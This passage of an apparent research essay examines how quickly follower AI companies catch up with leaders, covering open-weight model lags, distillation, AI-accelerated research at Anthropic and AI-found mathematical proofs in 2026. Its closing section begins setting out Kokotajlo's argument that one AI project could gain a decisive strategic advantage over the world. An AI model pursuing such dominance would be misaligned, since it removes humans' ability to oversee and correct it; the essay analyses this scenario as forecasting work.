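The regressions come closer to measuring what rivals learn, and they suggest that companies benefit a great deal from each other's research. However, they measure the effect of small changes among existing companies, most of which do a tiny share of the research in their field. In the later sample, the median pool of neighbours' research was more than 1,000 times the median company's own accumulated research.

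By the same elasticities, if a dominant company accounts for 10% of the research in its neighbours' pools and does 10% more research, its own productivity rises by about 0.14%, but each neighbour's rises by about 0.23%. A leader might well help its field as a whole more than itself, but it is hard to believe that it would help each follower more than itself. We therefore can't use these estimates to predict how much would leak from an AI project that did most of the research in its field, especially if it tried to prevent leaks.

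A project that used its inventions only to improve its own research would mostly fall outside these data. The regressions leave out companies without patents, and they measure productivity by sales, which such a project might not have. Nordhaus's method relies on profits and the costs of goods that people buy. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which kept its best tools to itself, would not have passed on its gains through lower prices while it was building its lead. But it would have earned little from those tools, so it would have needed investors or another business to fund its research.

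## Leading AI companies and their followers, 2022 to 2026

AI companies already use their own models to do AI research, so they resemble Hanson's UberTool more closely than the companies in the surveys of copying do. Outsiders can also track the progress of rival AI companies almost day by day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies, have mostly led the field since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They sell access to closed models, whose trained parameters they keep private. Many of their followers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

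### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by matching each major open-weight model with the first public closed model to score as high on a general index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

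When Moonshot released the model on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. The lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Several other major open-weight models were two to six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

These figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level, not how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' level, which was 368 on 3 December. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model scored 51 on a related index, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already scored 60.

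Other groups have used different tests:

- The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it asked when the best closed model had last been no better than the best open-weight one, within the margin of error.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks.
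- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of work for a human expert, before a model fails half the time.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises separate comparisons on cybersecurity and on reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.
- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using less public tests, according to FutureSearch.

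| Test | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka's comparison) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index (Epoch's comparison) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks | Mid-2026 | Just under 7 months for the best model |
| Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
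| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 8 months |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from how catching up is defined. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag rises from four months to six. The average gap in that period was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

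The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests but only five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks.

Long tasks can also produce larger lags than short ones. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace through step 11 with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but then stalled. AISI considers these simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

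At least one bias exaggerates the lag of open models behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by chance.

Trends in the lag depend even more on the choice of test. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend on one popular index and predicted, partly as a joke, that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed at just under five months. In coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while in most other areas it had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

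Mozilla's figures invite a similar extrapolation. The length of task that closed models can handle has doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that open-weight models handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

But the length that open-weight models can handle has doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. More likely, open-weight models have been catching up on techniques that the leaders introduced earlier, and their progress will probably slow as they get closer.

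### What unreleased models add to the lag

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic initially gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

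Followers also finish their models before they release them, so the true lag is

true lag = measured lag + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release

The true lag between leaders and followers is probably longer than the lag measured from release dates. Followers who want attention and customers have good reason to release quickly, whereas leaders may hold a model back for safety tests or to keep its abilities to themselves. If the leader waits four months to release a finished model, the follower waits one month and the measured lag is three months, the true lag is six months.

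### How closely the leaders match each other

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model on Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

By spring 2026 four companies were within 4.3 points of each other, less than four months of progress at 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February, Meta's Muse Spark 155.1 in early April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 a week later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 on 23 April. Each score has a wide margin of error, from about 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the order of the four is uncertain.

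The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model that has led the index since then was American.

### How knowledge reaches the followers

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show how much a follower can learn just from knowing that something works. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. OpenAI published charts showing that o1 improved with more training and more time to think, but it did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, which performed at a similar level to o1, 130 days after the release of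 o1-preview.

In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. It released a preview of its own reasoning model only 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek seems to have been working on the problem already and to have learned from o1 that it was worth a much larger effort, much as the bombing of Hiroshima settled Stalin's doubts about the atomic bomb.

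DeepSeek then spread the method further by describing it publicly and releasing R1's weights. It also trained smaller models from two open-weight families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on R1's answers and released the resulting models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

**Publications.** In March 2022 Google's DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, which showed how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. Meta built on them for its first Llama model in February 2023. By 2025 developers of open-weight models were using about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of training data to parameters, according to Epoch AI, because this produces small models that are cheap to run.

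The leaders now publish much less. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in 2023 left out the model's size and training method, and in 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying some papers by six months. When METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

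In the summer of 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. Less than a year later it released Muse Spark, which was close to the best models. Meta was also spending heavily on compute, so the new staff don't account for all of its progress.

Rivals responded with higher pay and lawsuits. Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had taken trade secrets to a job at OpenAI. California, where most of the leading companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In early 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States.

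**Open weights.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, study it and train it further without paying for the original training run. In August 2025, OpenAI released two large language models with open weights, its first since 2019. But Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models, kept those of Muse Spark private, and Alibaba has done the same with some of its best models.

Governments have done little to close this channel. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights. The rule did not cover weights that a company had already published, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. In 2026 US policymakers debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

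**Distillation.** In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If those figures are right, the amount of copying is a poor guide to the resulting model's quality, since MiniMax did not have the best model of the three.

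Companies have tried to stop distillation by hiding their models' reasoning, checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they were based. These measures are hard to enforce against customers who use intermediaries. A company can prevent distillation completely by keeping a model in-house, but then it gives up the revenue from selling access.

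Together these channels make imitation a regular part of the industry. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the period since 2022 into three eras, in which progress came mainly from larger models, then from reasoning, then from models that carry out long tasks on their own. At the start of each era a leading company jumped ahead, then others worked out what it had done. Open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. With only three eras, though, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

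### Compute and the cost of training

The leaders' most obvious advantage is compute. Google was probably the largest owner at the end of 2025, with roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, some of which it rents to competitors, including Anthropic. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known large AI clusters, and China had about 15%.

A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $45 billion, including its chips, and takes one to two years to build. If a newcomer with little compute finds a better training method, larger companies may therefore copy it before the newcomer can raise the money to use it at full scale. The United States has also restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, although it relaxed some of these limits in 2025.

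However, matching a level that someone else has already reached takes much less compute. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
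| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Less than six months after GPT-5 came out, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score using about 9% of the training compute. In Mansfield's sample of ordinary products, a copy cost about 65% as much as the original. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because training compute leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of collecting data. Compute alone does not put a company ahead. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored only one point higher, though it came out five months earlier.

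Compute may matter more as AI does more of the research. If two companies have equally good models but one has much more compute, that company can run many more automated researchers and test more of their ideas.

### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on research with internal models comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

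The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

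METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate because of the redactions.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Results from the internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Followers who can see only public models may therefore underestimate how fast the leader is moving.

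If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much:

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because they find methods that use it better. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to do all the extra work, so they must arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (If the two had contributed equally before, the figure would be exactly 3.) Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
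2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, the work has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and the second step depends heavily on assuming that work and compute matter equally. If experiments were the main bottleneck, AI would have to speed up researchers even more to double the rate of progress.

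Anthropic's competitors also use AI in their research, so this is an advantage over companies with worse models or less compute, but not necessarily over OpenAI or Google. The advantage might not last if the leading companies chose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, while METR's study was under way, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

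Outsiders may also learn of a speed-up late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, before further training that includes reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing these figures shows competitors where the company stands, but thought that shared safety measures were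 more urgent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would lower the loss by 0.117, which is more than three and a half years at the old rate would lower it.

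AI may have contributed to this, but there is a simpler explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The data fit this well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The loss should soon fall more slowly again if OpenAI was only catching up, but keep falling fast if AI is driving the improvement.

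Loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. The two curves can't show which company is ahead, because loss depends on the text each company tests on and how it splits that text into tokens.

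### Whether the lag has widened

In public measurements, the gap between leaders and followers has not clearly widened since the leaders sped up. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months for 2023 to 2025 to four months in early 2026, but AISI's estimate fell from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. Mozilla reports that the gap on Epoch's index averaged 8 points between January and May 2026 and was 5 points on 1 September. Moonshot's two latest flagship models were 95 and 64 days behind the leaders at launch.

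If the leaders have doubled their pace, followers who stay the same number of months behind must have sped up by about as much. Some of that speedup probably comes from using AI in their own research, and some from copying models that improve faster than before. Only the speedup from their own use of AI would continue if the leaders stopped releasing their best models.

The lag between companies' internal models could have grown without changing any of these figures. METR studied only Anthropic, so its results can't show whether Anthropic's unreleased models have pulled ahead of OpenAI's or Google's.

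## AI companies' results in mathematics in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs found with unreleased models, which gave outsiders an unusual view of what those models could do. OpenAI posted 722 papers on 6 October. For a few weeks, nearly all the best-known new results in mathematics came from one company.

### What OpenAI and others proved

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One of them concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

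The table lists fourteen of the most widely discussed results from 1 October to 5 December. In the first row, "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

| Date | Result | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture: for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard | OpenAI |
| 6 October | L = BPL: random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory | OpenAI |
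| 6 October and 24 November | Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^(9/4) steps, and no method needs fewer | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture, about how waves spread out | OpenAI |
| 26 October | The exponential time hypothesis, that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, is false | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions | OpenAI |
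| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture: for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data | Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, using a non-public Anthropic model |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, about how evenly prime numbers are spread | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with its model Claude |
| 20 November | A stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University |
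| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP: a formula called the permanent is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant | Anthropic, then OpenAI later that day |
| 23 November | The cheapest way to connect a network can be found in time proportional to the network's size, without random choices | Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, using OpenAI's public GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November | QIP(2) = PSPACE: a quantum proof with two messages is as powerful as one with many | Yupan Liu, with help from AI |
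| 24 November | The exact growth rate of the work needed for a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies | OpenAI |
| 4 December | The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false: some spaces match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly | OpenAI |

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the results of 6 October in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), and DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) covers those of 26 October. The Yang–Mills proof settles half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) covers the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers the December result.

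*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Alpöge was more involved in the Riemann proof. He steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

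### OpenAI's share of the prominent results

A simple way to estimate OpenAI's share is to count every result in the table equally, regardless of importance. If each result is credited to whoever published it, with VP ≠ VNP split evenly between Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI has 8.5 of the 14 results, or 61%. If each is credited to the maker of the AI model instead, OpenAI also gets the network algorithm, and its share rises to 68%.

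Each company's share depends heavily on which results are counted. Aaronson singled out at least eight more OpenAI results in an October post, and adding those would bring the company's share to 75%. OpenAI sorted its October papers into 372 groups. Counting every group would give it about 99%, but that would compare everything OpenAI published with only the most famous work of everyone else. Counting only the Millennium Prize Problems would favour Anthropic much more, since Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

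OpenAI's share also fell quickly. If the matrix result counts as an October one, OpenAI published all six of the October results in the table but earned only 1.5 of the seven points for November. These numbers are small and a different selection of results would change them, but it would be hard to choose a list of November's main results that OpenAI dominated as it had October's.

Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP suggests that it was close behind OpenAI, or level with it. Both companies proved that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix takes at least about

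e^(*c* × (log *n*)^*k*)

additions and multiplications, where *c* is a constant. This grows faster than any fixed power of *n* when *k* is above 1. Anthropic's proof gives *k* = 4/3 and OpenAI's gives 5/4, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, so Anthropic's result is slightly stronger. The difference also makes it unlikely that either company simply copied the other. However, OpenAI may have had its proof for some time and published it only when Anthropic did. Publication dates show when a company chose to announce a result, which can be well after it found the proof.

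None of these percentages is a share of all mathematics. Mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year, so even OpenAI's 722 would be at most a few per cent of the total. Most mathematics papers don't settle a famous conjecture, and many of the most useful ones introduce a definition or ask a new question, while the AI models solved problems that people had posed. Nine of the table's fourteen results are in theoretical computer science, partly because Aaronson works in that field and often writes about it.

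### Cheap proofs from a closed model

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

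The Navier–Stokes proof was far more expensive. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of work for one agent. TechSpot puts the computing cost at millions of dollars.

For most of the October results, a university could have afforded the three hours of computing per problem but did not have the model. OpenAI says it is working to release the model. Until it does, the company can decide which problems to try first and when others can use the model.

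More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped assemble asked AI developers to stop testing proprietary models on advanced problems. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but kept testing.

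### What outsiders learned from OpenAI

Word of the Unique Games proof had reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, by 11 September, 25 days before OpenAI published it. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. The companies Mansfield studied also tended to hear of a rival's project long before it was finished. A rumour of a proof can be especially useful in mathematics because it suggests that the conjecture is true and that looking for a counterexample is a waste of time.

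Outsiders could also use the proofs themselves. By November, outside researchers had re-proved the faster method of matrix multiplication that OpenAI published on 6 October, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). By 19 October, human experts had also worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

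Other proofs were much harder to learn from. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. She asked Astra, OpenAI's public model, for the main properties of one part of the construction, and it pieced them together from claims scattered throughout the paper. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as computer code. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

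A complete proof includes every essential step, unlike BASF's ammonia patents, but readers may still learn very little from it about how to prove the next theorem. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

Outsiders also produced results with OpenAI's public models. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas of their network algorithm, a kind computer scientists had sought for decades, were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had checked, simplified and clarified them. By late November such help was so common that Liu's use of it to prove QIP(2) = PSPACE "didn't even raise an eyebrow", Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. He thought that even in 2025 the result would have been one of the year's best in its field.

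A company that sells access to its models shares its ability to produce new results as well as the results themselves. Physical Superintelligence even used a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Companies can withdraw access to their models, but they can't take back a published proof.

### What OpenAI took from earlier work

Before publishing its Yang–Mills proof, OpenAI gave it to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The committee checked the proof and found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to support the claim, so it wrote stronger tests of its own, which the proof passed. It also concluded that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

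This was a knowledge spillover from human researchers to OpenAI. Researchers mostly publish for free and rely on citations to show what they contributed, so a missing citation deprives them of much of their reward. The missing citation also makes the AI company look more independent than it was. The 61% estimate credits OpenAI with the whole Yang–Mills proof, although the proof builds on other people's work.

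Mathematicians also helped to create the tools for checking the proofs. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Human experts have carefully checked its main library of definitions, Mathlib, and AI companies build on it. These results fit Hanson's claim that advances in one area depend on advances in many others, since OpenAI and Anthropic relied on generations of published mathematics. But the companies could use this work without giving much back, so their dependence on it did not stop them from pulling ahead of the people who produced it.

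### What carries over to technology

Computers can check a proof written in Lean far faster than anyone could test most inventions. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of code (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The day after Alpöge announced it, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

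People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation

*a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In Lean, the usual type for whole numbers includes zero, so a version that leaves out the word "positive" is false, because *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution. More advanced theorems can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. For about 38 of OpenAI's October papers, the accompanying Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI had not said that it did.

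Even so, checking the Yang–Mills proof took the committee weeks, whereas ASML spent years making its light source powerful enough for volume production. Engineers have to build and test a machine to know whether it works, and doctors have to try a drug on patients, so an AI model that can produce hundreds of proofs in a few weeks would not produce new drugs or chipmaking machines at the same rate. Mathematics is therefore an unusually favourable field for a company whose main advantage is a better model. AI research falls in between, because a new training method needs experiments, but a company can run many of them on computers it already owns.

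Mathematicians also expect to see a whole proof before they accept a result, so a company that wants recognition has to publish, though it sometimes does so after a delay. The Yang–Mills committee withheld the material while checking it, and many researchers complained. The committee released the first part around 10 November (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*) and everything else it had on 25 November. It still argued for a short, fixed delay in future, but said physicists as a whole should decide.

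A company has less reason to publish a result that is worth money. Faster matrix multiplication could be valuable, because training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the number of steps grows as *n*³ with the method taught in schools and as *n*^(9/4) with the new one. When *n* is 10,000, these formulas differ by a factor of a thousand, but they leave out constant factors, which have made earlier methods with low exponents useless in practice. If OpenAI found a method that actually made training much cheaper, it would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

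Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain, from several reliable sources, that AI companies were holding back at least one major result in cryptography, though he was much less sure what it was. They may be protecting people who rely on codes that the result would break. British government cryptographers once kept public-key cryptography secret too. The published proofs therefore show only part of what the companies have discovered, and probably leave out some of the results that would give their owner the greatest advantage.

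## What models predict if AI research is automated

Suppose a follower reaches every new AI capability four months after the leader, which is close to recent measurements for open-weight models. The capability gap between them is then the progress the leader made in the last four months. If automated research doubles the pace of both companies and the follower is still four months behind, the gap grows to eight months of progress at the old pace. If progress becomes ten times faster, with the same four-month lag, the gap grows to 40 months of progress at the old pace.

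The lag could also shrink. Suppose the follower spends one month of its four-month lag finding out what the leader has done and the other three reproducing it. Automation might speed up only the reproduction, or both. The table gives the lag in each case and, in brackets, the gap in months of progress at the old pace.

| Pace of progress | Copying stays as slow as before | Only reproduction speeds up | Finding out speeds up too |
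|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 4 months (4) | 4 months (4) | 4 months (4) |
| Twice as fast | 4 months (8) | 2.5 months (5) | 2 months (4) |
| Ten times as fast | 4 months (40) | 1.3 months (13) | 12 days (4) |

If the follower stays four months behind, it will have everything the leader has today in four months, so the leader has to use even a large lead quickly. If progress levels off, the follower catches up completely within four months.

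### What sets the length of the lag

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also learns from the leader:

follower's progress per month = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Gan sets *δ* at about 0.106, so knowledge from the leader closes about 11% of the follower's capability gap each month. Capability is 0 when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research, and 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. On this scale, the follower starts 0.058 behind the leader. In the first month it gains about 0.0062 from the leader and 0.0014 from its own research, so about 81% of that month's progress comes from the leader.

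If the leader stopped, this follower would need 12 months to catch up, even though it is only six months behind, because as the gap closes it has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely more on its own research. Both figures are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose *δ* to fit them. The model adds estimates of how the catch-up time changes under other assumptions. For instance, with as much compute as the leader, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months.

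The equation also implies a maximum lag. If the leader advances at a steady speed *v* and the follower's own research adds *u*, the gap settles at (*v* − *u*) / *δ*, which is a lag of

(1 − *u*/*v*) / *δ* months

Even a follower that did no research would end up only about 9.4 months behind (1/*δ*, or 1/0.106). A faster leader would make more progress in those months, but the maximum lag would stay the same. To lengthen it, the leader would have to reduce *δ* by leaking less. Halving *δ* would double the maximum lag.

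### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could become dominant even without a sudden jump in capability. *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* starts from Christiano's picture of a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo then reasoned as follows:

1. In the industrial era, a 30-year lead over everyone else would have been enough to conquer the world. Germany in 1939, for example, could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910.
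2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years contains as much technology as those 30 years did.
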